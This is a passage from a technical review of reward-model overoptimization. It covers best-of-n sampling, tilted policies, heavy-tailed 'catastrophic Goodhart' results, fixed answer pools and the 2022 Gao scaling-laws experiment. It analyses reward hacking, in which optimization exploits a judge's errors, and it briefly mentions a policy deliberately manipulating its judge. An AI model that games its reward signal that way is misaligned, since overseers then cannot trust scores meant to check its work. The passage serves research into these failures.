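| 100 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0.005% | 99.995% |

A developer who tests this system at n = 100 will see mostly good answers and some cases of the common exploit. If the developer then fixed the judge's error on that exploit, the system would look sound at n = 1,000 too, where the rare exploit appears in 1% of outputs. At n = 100,000, the rare exploit would appear in 63%.

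If the judge overrates a rare flaw only moderately, raising n first makes the flaw more likely and then less likely. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a rare flaw at score quantile 0.99 by n × 0.99^(n−1), which is about 37 at n = 100 but only 0.04 at n = 1,000. At n = 1,000, the flaw is more than twenty times rarer than under the base policy, because some other draw nearly always outscores it. A flaw at quantile u gets its largest boost near n = 1/(1 − u), so larger values of n favor the flaws the judge overrates most.

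### Policies with a built-in ceiling

A tilted policy also has a worst-case limit if the judge's scores lie between 0 and some maximum R. The factor e^(score/τ) then lies between 1 and e^(R/τ). Rescaling divides by the average factor, which is at least 1, so no answer becomes more than e^(R/τ) times as likely as before. With R = 1 and τ = 0.145, this limit is about 1,000, the same as for best-of-1,000.

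However, the limit grows exponentially as τ falls. Halving τ to about 0.073 raises the limit from 1,000 to around 900,000, and at that setting the one-in-a-million flaw appears 48% of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that policies of this exponential kind can have an enormous worst-case ratio while their average ratio stays small. In a milder case, setting τ to 0.145 makes the same flaw about 1,000 times more likely, but the flaw is still so rare that the policy's average ratio is only 2.

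How close the tilted policy comes to its limit depends on how many answers share the high scores. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tilted policy with a divergence of 5.91 nats has τ ≈ 0.001. The guaranteed limit is then e^1000, which is too large to be useful, but the actual largest ratio is about 1,001, almost the same as for best-of-1,000. The ratio stays this low because many answers score near the top and share the added probability. A judge that gives high scores to very few answers is much more dangerous, because the added probability is concentrated on those few.

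These limits apply to the exact tilted policy, and nothing in the calculation prevents a partly trained model from exceeding them on some answer.

Sriraman and Block propose a method that limits the ratio by drawing N answers and returning a random one from the best N/M, rounded up. Each flawed draw is returned with probability at most M/N, and the expected number of flawed draws is Np, so the flaw appears with probability at most Mp. With M = 1,000, a one-in-a-million flaw appears at most 0.1% of the time, even if N is a million. Ordinary best-of-n with a million draws would return it 63% of the time if flawed answers always got the top score.

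By design, however, the method skips some of the highest-scored draws, including good ones. A developer also has to choose M, much as best-of-n requires choosing n. For this reason, Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless it is important that adding samples can't make results worse.

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the average ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the base model's, rather than on the average logarithm of that ratio. The optimal policy then multiplies each answer's base probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For scores between 0 and R, the multiplier can't exceed 1 + R/β. This limit grows linearly with 1/β, whereas the limit under a KL penalty grows exponentially.

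### When scores have no upper limit

Reward models usually have no maximum score because, as Mroueh notes, their final layer typically outputs an unrestricted number. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, so that a few answers get extreme scores, a policy can have a very high average score with almost no divergence from the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

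A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) × P(score > x) tends to infinity for every t > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but normal distributions are not.

They prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy score above M and a KL divergence below ε. The result applies to language models because the policy chooses each token and the score depends only on the finished text.

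To prove it, pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions unchanged. These answers all score more than t, so for large t they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln[1/P(score > t)].

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence tends to zero as t increases. Since c can be any number, the average score can be as high as we like.

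Suppose, for example, that the probability of scoring above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. The base policy's average score is then 1.5. Answers scoring above 10,000 have a total probability of one in a trillion and an average score of 15,000. Raising their total probability to one in a thousand lifts the policy's average score to about 16.5, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.02 nats. Best-of-1,000 averages only about 13.5 on the same distribution, even though its KL divergence is 5.91 nats. Raising the total probability of answers scoring above ten million to one in 10,000 would bring the average to about 1,500, with a KL divergence of less than 0.004 nats.

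In this example, the policy with a divergence of 0.02 nats makes its favoured answers a billion times more likely. Best-of-n would need at least a billion draws to do that. Heavy-tailed errors can also harm best-of-n, but the harm comes from drawing many answers and can't occur at a divergence near zero.

The theorem above concerns only the proxy score. To extend the analysis to true quality, Kwa and colleagues also assume that true quality is light-tailed, so the heavy tail comes from the judge's errors. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence near zero then has an average true quality near that of the base policy. Together, the two results imply that the proxy score can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero and true quality doesn't improve. This holds even if the judge's errors depend on true quality.

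This cannot happen when scores are light-tailed. Mroueh shows that if scores under the base policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average score can rise by at most σ√(2 × KL). At 0.02 nats, that limit is 0.2σ. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the tilted policy's true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

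The theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. With a fixed penalty per nat of divergence, Kwa and colleagues think the proxy score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true quality might grow too. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. Training can then raise the average score by making exploits more extreme, and can offset the extra divergence by producing fewer exploits or by giving up some true quality. Once exploits account for most of the average score, giving up quality barely lowers it. They argue informally that quality will then probably end up near the base policy's level.

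Kwa and colleagues tested whether real judges are heavy-tailed. They scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. A smaller reward model's scores for random token sequences also looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. A sample of 16,000 gives little information about answers rarer than one in 16,000, so they also ran the gradient-based search described above. Its best sequence scored only about 2.2. This evidence favours light tails for these two models, but a stronger search might still find extreme scores.

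A judge that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest score, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem matters in practice if scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Grades from one to ten don't, so a judge that uses that scale can't produce this runaway average. It can still give top marks to a one-in-a-million flaw, and 5.91 nats are enough for a policy to produce that flaw 48% of the time.

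### Common flaws and repeated selection

A limit of n times p is weak when p is large. If a tenth of the base policy's answers have a flaw that gets the top score, best-of-10 returns a flawed answer 65% of the time and best-of-44 does so 99% of the time. The bound on ranking errors, nε, is also weak when ε is large. If the judge misranks one pair in five, nε reaches 1 at n = 5, so the bound is uninformative for any n of 5 or more.

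In practice, a developer has to estimate p from a sample. Someone who reads 10,000 base-policy answers and never sees the flaw can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.03%. With the same confidence, the flaw rate is then below 3% for best-of-100 and below 26% for best-of-1,000. Showing that it is below 1% at n = 1,000 would take about 300,000 answers without the flaw. If all we know about a policy is that its divergence is 5.91 nats, its flaw rate could still be as high as 79% after 10,000 base-policy answers without the flaw.

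The value of p also varies between prompts. The n-fold limit applies to each prompt separately, and uneven rates can only lower the overall chance of a flawed output. If the base policy always gives flawed answers to one prompt in a thousand and never to any other, the overall rate stays at 0.1% for every n. A limit on the KL divergence averaged over prompts is less restrictive. With an average of 5.91 nats, a policy could always produce a one-in-a-million flaw on about 43% of prompts and leave the rest unchanged.

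The limit applies to a single round of selection among complete answers, and it multiplies with each further round. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* also analyses blockwise best-of-n, which draws n versions of the next stretch of text, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. Each block can multiply a probability by up to n, so ten blocks with n = 4 can multiply it by up to 4^10, or about a million.

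Suppose a flawed answer consists of ten blocks, each of which the base policy would choose a quarter of the time, and the judge prefers the flawed version at every step. The base policy produces the whole answer about once in a million attempts. Blockwise best-of-4 produces it 2.2% of the time, while ordinary best-of-4, which generates the same amount of text, produces it at most 0.0004% of the time.

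Training on selected answers has a similar effect. If a developer trained a model to imitate best-of-1,000 perfectly, then ran best-of-1,000 on the new model with the same judge, the result would match best-of-1,000,000 on the original model. A flaw that gets the top score and occurs in one in a million of the original model's outputs would appear in 0.1% of outputs after the first round and 63% after the second.

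## Theory and fixed answer pools: when choosing from more samples lowers true quality

Drawing more answers never lowers the average proxy score, but it eventually lowers average true quality if the answers at the very top of the judge's ranking are worse than those slightly below them. Theorists can state exactly when this happens, but experimental results differ on how often it happens with real judges.

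### Quality along the judge's ranking

Let Q(u) be the average true quality of base-policy answers at score quantile u. If answers are simply right or wrong, Q(0.9) is the share of correct answers among those at the 90th percentile of the judge's scores. Best-of-n returns an answer from quantile u with density n·u^(n−1), so its average true quality is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

*Whether or Where?* bases its analysis on this identity. Two judges with the same Q give the same quality at every n, even if their scores are very different.

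As n increases, the weight n·u^(n−1) shifts into roughly the top 1/n of the ranking. At n = 64, almost half of it lies above quantile 0.99. Suppose the share of correct answers rises steadily with the judge's score, with Q(u) = u, but the top 1% of answers are all wrong. Best-of-n then picks a correct answer 49% of the time at n = 1, 81% at n = 10, 36% at n = 100 and almost never at n = 1,000.

An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect this fault. Such tests usually measure how often the judge ranks the better of two answers higher, and only 2% of random pairs include an answer from the top 1%. Correcting the judge's scores for those answers could therefore raise its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

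A similar formula gives the value of one more draw. The extra draw matters only if it beats the best answer so far. The best of the first n draws lies below quantile u with probability u^n, and the new draw lies above u with probability 1 − u, so

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n · (1 − u) dQ(u).

The integral adds up the changes in Q across quantiles u, weighting each by the chance that the new draw moves the selection past u. This weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1). In the example, the tenth draw leaves average quality unchanged, because the benefit of moving up the good part of the ranking exactly offsets the risk of landing in the faulty top 1%. Every later draw lowers average quality.

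### How many times quality can turn

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction. The winning bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, and the judge has often overrated the top-scored answer. This "winner's curse" doesn't by itself make extra draws harmful. If true quality and the judge's error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, best-of-64 returns an answer with an average score of about 3.3 and an average true quality of about 1.7. For best-of-1,000, the figures rise to about 4.6 and 2.3, so true quality improves even though the judge's overestimate also grows.

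Khalaf and colleagues also prove a theorem about the shape of V(n). It covers selection methods with a single setting that steadily shifts probability towards higher-scored answers as it increases. Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson both qualify. For these methods, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once, which leaves four cases.

| Case | True quality as n grows |
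|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls from the start |

A single peak would make n easy to choose, since a developer could raise it until quality stopped improving. The same paper offers HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the n where quality peaks, using a set of answers with both proxy and true scores.

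The theorem can't hold for every bounded, non-negative measure of true quality, although it is stated that generally. Suppose the answers in the bottom half of the judge's ranking are wrong, those between quantiles 0.5 and 0.9 are right, those between 0.9 and 0.9999 are wrong, and the few above that are right. Best-of-n is then correct 60% of the time at n = 3, 1% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 10,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again as n grows.

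*Whether or Where?* proves a version that allows for such cases. It shows that V never changes direction more often than Q does, because averaging over quantiles can smooth out a change of direction in Q but can't add one. If Q only rises, so does V. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V has at most one peak, so a developer can safely stop at the first extra draw that fails to help.

### Which scoring errors cause a decline

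The shape of Q near the top depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. *Whether or Where?* starts from a simple model in which the score is a bounded true quality plus an error independent of that quality.

Let correct answers have quality 1 and wrong ones quality 0. An answer with score s is then either a correct answer with an error of s − 1 or a wrong answer with an error of s. By Bayes' rule,

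odds that it is correct = base odds × p(s − 1)/p(s),

where p is the probability density of the error. A high score is strong evidence of correctness only if the smaller error is much more likely than the larger one. The table shows the share of correct answers at each score when half of all answers are correct. The Student's t distribution has three degrees of freedom, and in the last column the errors are normal but have twice the standard deviation on wrong answers.

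| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error | Larger errors on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 1.5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% | under 0.1% |

When scoring errors are normally distributed, large errors are so rare that an extremely high score almost guarantees a correct answer. Best-of-n therefore keeps improving as n grows, but slowly, because the highest of n scores grows only about as fast as the square root of ln n.

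The tails of a Laplace distribution shrink by a constant factor with each additional unit of error. Here that factor is e, so every score above 1 multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by e, however high the score is. Best-of-n therefore levels off at 73% correct.

Student's t errors are heavy-tailed, like those behind Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic Goodhart result. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is hardly any evidence of correctness. Best-of-n accuracy rises above the base policy's 50% at moderate n but returns to it as n grows, so there must be a best finite n. *Whether or Where?* calculates it as 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22 to 24 for five, where fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. Tripling the size of the errors mainly lowers the peak accuracy and hardly changes the best n.

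The general theorem covers any bounded measure of quality. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of p falls for very large errors. As n grows, best-of-n approaches

average of (quality × e^(λ·quality)) ÷ average of e^(λ·quality),

with both averages taken over base-policy answers. This is the average quality of a tilted policy that uses true quality as its score and has τ = 1/λ. For normal errors λ is infinite, and the limit is the best possible quality. For Laplace errors it is a fixed positive number, which gives a plateau. For heavy-tailed errors it is zero, which gives the base average.

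If otherwise normal errors include even a tiny heavy-tailed component, quality eventually falls back to the base average as n grows. The rarer the component, the larger n must be before the decline appears.

With independent errors, then, the worst long-run outcome is the base average. The last column of the table shows that best-of-n can do worse than random choice when errors depend on quality. The judge in that column ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 67% of the time. But its errors are more spread out on wrong answers, so wrong answers get nearly all the highest scores, and best-of-n eventually returns almost only wrong answers. *Whether or Where?* proves that when errors are normal and their spread depends on quality, best-of-n converges to whichever quality level has the most spread. Light-tailed errors therefore don't prevent this failure if the judge's errors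 vary most on bad answers.

### Simulated judges

The paper checks these predictions in 162 simulated settings, which combine nine types of error, six levels of correlation between score and true quality, and three distributions of true quality. Each setting uses 20,000 sets of 512 answers. The paper counts a decline only if the 95% confidence interval for the fall from the peak to n = 512 lies entirely above zero, after adjusting for the fact that the peak was chosen using the same data.

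True quality was evenly distributed in 54 of the settings, and it declined in 24 of those. All 24 had Student's t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom. Normal and Laplace errors never produced a decline in these settings. With 30 degrees of freedom, the theory still predicts that quality will eventually fall back to the base average, but so slowly that it was still rising at n = 512.

Making the judge more accurate overall delayed the decline and made it smaller. With the heaviest-tailed errors, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the decline after it from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true quality.

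Another 12 settings used normally distributed errors whose spread depended on quality. Quality declined in four of the six settings where errors were largest on bad answers. The worst fall was 1.94 standard deviations, and since no answer was more than 1.73 standard deviations above average, selection must have ended up doing worse than random choice. In another of the four, quality fell by 0.60 standard deviations even though the judge ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

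These simulations mostly confirm the mathematics. They can't show which kinds of error real judges make.

### Fixed pools of real answers

To measure V(n) for a real judge, researchers can generate K answers to each question once, then score and check them all. They don't need to run best-of-n separately for every n. If the answers are sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the j-th answer wins a draw of n from the pool with probability

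C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging correctness with these weights gives the whole curve up to n = K. A second judge can then score exactly the same answers, so any difference between the curves comes from the judges.

*Whether or Where?* used the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 school-level word problems from GSM8K. Four open reward models scored each answer once with the question and once without it, which gave 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and input.

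No judge that saw the question showed a decline in correctness that met the paper's statistical test. The only clear decline came when Tulu-3 8B judged MATH-500 answers without seeing the question. Among the values of n compared, correctness peaked at n = 4, rather than at 64 as it did with the question, and then fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). Removing the question also moved the accuracy of the top 1% of answers by score from 5.4 points above average to 3.1 points below.

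The missing question did not fully explain the failure. A follow-up test replaced the question with the words "Question omitted" but kept the usual conversation format. The peak was then at n = 96, and the later fall of 0.8 points could have been noise. The original answer-only test had presented the answer as the user's message instead of the assistant's, and this unfamiliar format may have caused much of the failure.

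The answers that won in the failing condition were shorter than the rest, had fewer equations, and less often put the final answer in a box. The grading script marked answers by extracting the boxed result, so some of the lost correctness may be due to missing boxes more than bad mathematics.

Tulu's average accuracy had also dropped, from 74% of pairs to 58%, so an ordinary test would have revealed a problem, but not how much worse the selected answers would be. On GSM8K without the question, the same judge ranked only 57% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-256 was 0.2 points below the peak.

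### Failures on programming tasks

The broadest test in *Whether or Where?* uses PPE, a public collection in which one of four language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The prompts cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Using 13 learned reward models on these five tasks gives 65 combinations of judge and task. For each combination, the test compares the four highest-scored answers to a prompt with the average answer.

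The top four were worse than average in six of the 65 combinations, all on programming tasks. As a check, the paper tried a crude judge that scores answers by verbosity. That judge's top answers were worse than average on all five tasks, so the method can detect failures outside programming.

| Reward model, on programming tasks | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Correctness lost from best n to n = 32 |
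|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus passes the strict test for a rise followed by a fall. The last four judges fit Khalaf and colleagues' case of immediate decline. They rank programs less accurately than a coin flip, and a developer would do best not to select with them at all.

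The wrong programs that scored highly looked polished. Compared with other wrong programs, they were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid code, define the requested function and include documentation. They were less likely to contain examples or checks of their own output.

Starling-7B's scores looked roughly normal in Kwa and colleagues' tests, so its failure here fits the point that the distribution of a reward model's scores doesn't determine which answers get the highest ones. *Whether or Where?* used half of the prompts to predict whether limiting n would help on the other half. Across all the judges, the spread of the top scores was a poor predictor, at 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking the correctness of the top four answers reached 0.98, and pairwise accuracy reached 0.97. Pairwise accuracy is an average, so it can miss a fault at the top of the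 ranking, but it missed little in this collection.

Limiting n in this way raised correctness on unseen prompts by 9.2 points across the six failing combinations, compared with always using n = 32. A version of soft best-of-n that works on score quantiles raised it by the same amount. Aminian and colleagues also find that soft best-of-n reduces overoptimization, especially when the judge is poor.

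A judge's failures also depend on which model wrote the answers. Among programs written by Llama-3-8B, the four that Eurus scored highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average, but among those written by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were 12.7 points less accurate. A developer therefore can't certify a judge on one model's answers and assume it is safe to use with any other model.

### An experiment with larger declines

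In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report much more frequent declines. They drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them mainly with the OASST reward model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Problem set | Judge's score, best n | Judge's score, n = 512 | Score with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
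|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty comes from a method called caution, which trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of its prediction error from the score. The network was trained only on problems from the GSM8K training set, which makes the other two problem sets a harder test. Predicting the features of a randomly initialized network instead, a standard technique for detecting novelty, worked much less well.

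On all three problem sets, selecting by the penalty alone at n = 512 gave better results than selecting by the judge's score at its best n. For these problems, looking typical was a better sign that an answer was correct than a high OASST score. The large declines are therefore evidence about selection with a weak judge, and stronger judges may do better.

The choice of judge doesn't fully explain why Yu and colleagues' results differ from those in *Whether or Where?*, because both studies tested the 1-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues show its performance rising and then falling, whereas *Whether or Where?* reports a fall of 0.7 points by n = 256 that could have been noise. The studies used different language models to generate the answers, their largest values of n differed by a factor of two, and *Whether or Where?* set a stricter standard for counting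 a drop as a decline.

Answer format may matter here too. In an example from Yu and colleagues, OASST ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000 even though it ignored the instructions for presenting the result. Caution moved it to 996th place. Many BigBench-Hard questions offer only a few options, so guessing would score far above 1.7%. A score that low suggests many of the selected answers had no result the grading script could read. Preferring such answers is an error by the judge, since the instructions asked for a particular format, but it isn't the same as preferring bad reasoning.

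### Average quality or win rate

Some theorists ask how much harm best-of-n could do at worst, given the judge's average error. Huang and colleagues measure that error as the mean squared error over the base policy's answers. Sriraman and Block report that Huang and colleagues prove best-of-n is suboptimal by this worst-case standard and exploits the judge's errors when n is large.

A small average error gives little protection when n is large. The n-fold limit implies only that the judge's mean squared error on the answers best-of-n returns is at most n times its mean squared error on base-policy answers. If the original mean squared error is 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge can overstate average quality by at most 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 the maximum is 1, the full width of the scale, so the limit guarantees nothing. A single flaw can cause most of this overstatement. If one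 answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and the judge scores the rest correctly, the mean squared error is 0.0001, and best-of-10,000 returns a worthless answer 63% of the time.

A small n avoids rare errors but may miss the best answers. How large n must be to find them depends on the coverage (average probability ratio) of the good policy a developer hopes to match. Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-n sampling uses the chi-squared penalty described earlier. Their guarantee for it is optimal, and its performance doesn't deteriorate as n grows.

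In practice the advantage is less clear. Sriraman and Block report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly outperformed this alternative in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. Yu and colleagues consider the alternative too conservative because it penalizes unusual answers whether or not the judge is likely to be wrong about them.

Sriraman and Block also dispute the use of squared error to measure the judge. Developers often train judges on comparisons, so a numerical "true quality" may have no clear meaning. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect which answer best-of-n picks. They propose measuring the judge by how often it misranks pairs, and the policy by its win rate against the base policy, where the answer with higher true quality wins.

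By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among methods that can only sample answers and score them. Their proof compares it with any target policy one might hope to match. Up to a constant factor, for any M > 0, the shortfall in win rate is at most

(M + n)·ε + E(M) + e^(−n/M).

Here ε is the share of base-policy pairs that the judge misranks, and E(M) is the part of the target policy's probability that exceeds M times the base policy's. Suppose the target policy returns only the truly best 1% of answers, which makes each of them 100 times as likely, so that E(100) = 0. With ε = 0.0001 and M = 100, the expression is 0.39 at n = 100, 0.07 at n = 500 and 0.51 at n = 5,000. It is high at small n because the samples may miss good answers, and at large n because of the judge's errors. The expression is an upper limit on the shortfall in quality, so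 its rise at large n weakens the guarantee but does not necessarily mean that quality falls.

Best-of-n looks better by win rate than by average quality partly because win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is. Suppose best-of-n improves 99 answers in 100 by one point each and makes the remaining one 1,000 points worse. Average quality falls by about nine points, but that one answer can lower the win rate by at most one percentage point. The choice of measure therefore matters most when a few very bad or very good answers matter more than the typical one.

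The dispute disappears when answers are either right or wrong. Win rate is then 50% plus half the gain in correctness, so the two measures agree about which n is best. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-n is also optimal in this case under Huang and colleagues' analysis, if n is well chosen. Neither analysis shows that it is safe to raise n indefinitely, and a developer needs an independent measure of true quality to choose n well.

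### What a fixed pool leaves out

A pool with K answers per question can't rule out a decline beyond n = K. *Whether or Where?* proves that for any curve measured up to K, another judge could produce a curve that is arbitrarily close up to K but later returns to its base average. Suppose a judge's top-scored 1 in 25,600 answers are all wrong. With 256 answers per question, this flaw can lower correctness by only about one percentage point at n = 256, which is too small to detect given the intervals in these experiments. At n = 100,000, the judge would pick one of these wrong answers 98% of the time. The finding that declines are rare therefore applies only up to n = 256 in the mathematics pools and n = 32 in PPE.

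The estimates also become less certain near the end of the curve. At n = 256, only the highest-scored answer to each question counts, so the result for MATH-500 depends on 500 of the 128,000 answers. The full pool would still contain about five answers with the 1-in-25,600 flaw, and a researcher who read the highest-scored wrong answers might notice it.

A fixed pool also can't show what happens when a policy learns from the judge. Q describes the base policy's answers, but each training update in effect makes the policy a different model. Its answers change, and so do which of them score highest and how good those are. The Eurus results show how much this can matter, because the judge's highest-scoring programs were better than average when one model wrote them and worse than average when another did.

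## Controlled experiments: best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward model

Finding out what happens when a policy learns from the judge requires running best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same judge and measuring true quality under both, as researchers at OpenAI did in 2022. True quality rose and then fell with each method, but both changes took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted true quality against the proxy score.

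### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters in place of human graders. They drew pairs of answers from a policy, scored both with the gold model, and always recorded the higher-scored answer as preferred. Of the resulting 100,000 comparisons, they used 90,000 to train proxy reward models and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each method then optimized against a proxy alone, and the gold model graded the resulting answers.

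The base policy in most runs was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had been trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. For best-of-n, the team drew up to 1,000 answers per prompt at first and up to 60,000 in a later test. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes many small updates and limits the size of each. They applied no penalty for distance from the base policy, except in one set of runs. They shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores so that one point equals one standard deviation.

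### Two curves for the gold score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues work with d because, for small changes to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change. They found that these formulas fit the average gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ by method and proxy. In the best-of-n curve, αd is a gain that grows in proportion to distance, and βd² is a loss that is negligible at first but grows faster. In the reinforcement learning curve, the average gain per unit of distance is α − β log d, which falls by the same amount each time d doubles, so the decline sets in more gradually.

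The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gold score is α²/(4β). The paper labels its plot of predicted maximum scores α/(2β), but that expression gives the position of the peak. The gold score returns to the base policy's level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the same steps with natural logarithms give a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d. The score returns to the base level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

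The paper shows its coefficients only in plots, so these values are purely illustrative: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.18 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | n needed | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.00 |
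| 35 | 4 × 10^15 | out of reach | 1.07 |
| 100 | – | out of reach | 0.86 |

With these values, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats and reinforcement learning at 35. A developer who raised n from 147 to 1,000 would lose only about 0.05 points, so the early decline is easy to miss.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the curve fitted to the earlier results predicted the new gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated from smaller to larger divergences, though they had already seen results at the larger divergences when they chose it. This formula must fail very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

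They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which grow roughly in proportion to d but not closely enough for a straight line to predict them.

### What the coefficients depend on

Larger proxies gave better results under both methods. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy, and only β changed.

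More training data also helped, although the trend was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on a small dataset four times instead of once didn't improve the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion and found that the larger policy did not exploit the judge noticeably faster. It started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They tested only two sizes, and they warn that a policy able to manipulate its judge deliberately might not follow this pattern.

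Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of scoring error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a fixed share of every proxy gain is real:

share = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

The rest of the gain is luck. This "regressional" effect makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which affects α, but it can't make the gold score fall. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the decline, and so most of β, to an "extremal" effect, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from and the proxy ranks them less accurately. That fits the earlier result that best-of-n lowers quality only when the judge's ranking fails near the top. This attribution is an interpretation, since the experiment didn't measure the two effects separately.

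The reinforcement learning curve also leads to a prediction about replacing the judge during training. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stretches and trains a fresh proxy on new comparisons before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each stretch contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

d(α − β log d + β log k),

so replacing the judge adds β·d·log k to the gold score. With the illustrative coefficients, using two judges instead of one over the distance to the peak would add about 0.74 points. The formula can't hold for very large k, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

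### Same judge, different distances

In *Lecture 9* of his course on training with human feedback, Lambert says that reinforcement learning in the 2022 plots shows roughly ten times more KL divergence than best-of-n, with a much sharper downturn for small proxies. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n and with roughly the square of the number of training steps in PPO without a KL penalty.

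Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how hard different methods have optimized. In the illustrative example, a KL limit of 4 nats would stop best-of-n at its peak but would stop reinforcement learning after it had achieved about 70% of its possible gain.

The proxy score gives a better comparison. At a given proxy score, the two methods had similar, though not identical, gold scores. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold, so its proxy score had to rise further to match best-of-n's gold score. Best-of-n used KL divergence more efficiently in this experiment, but reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

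### What the KL penalty did

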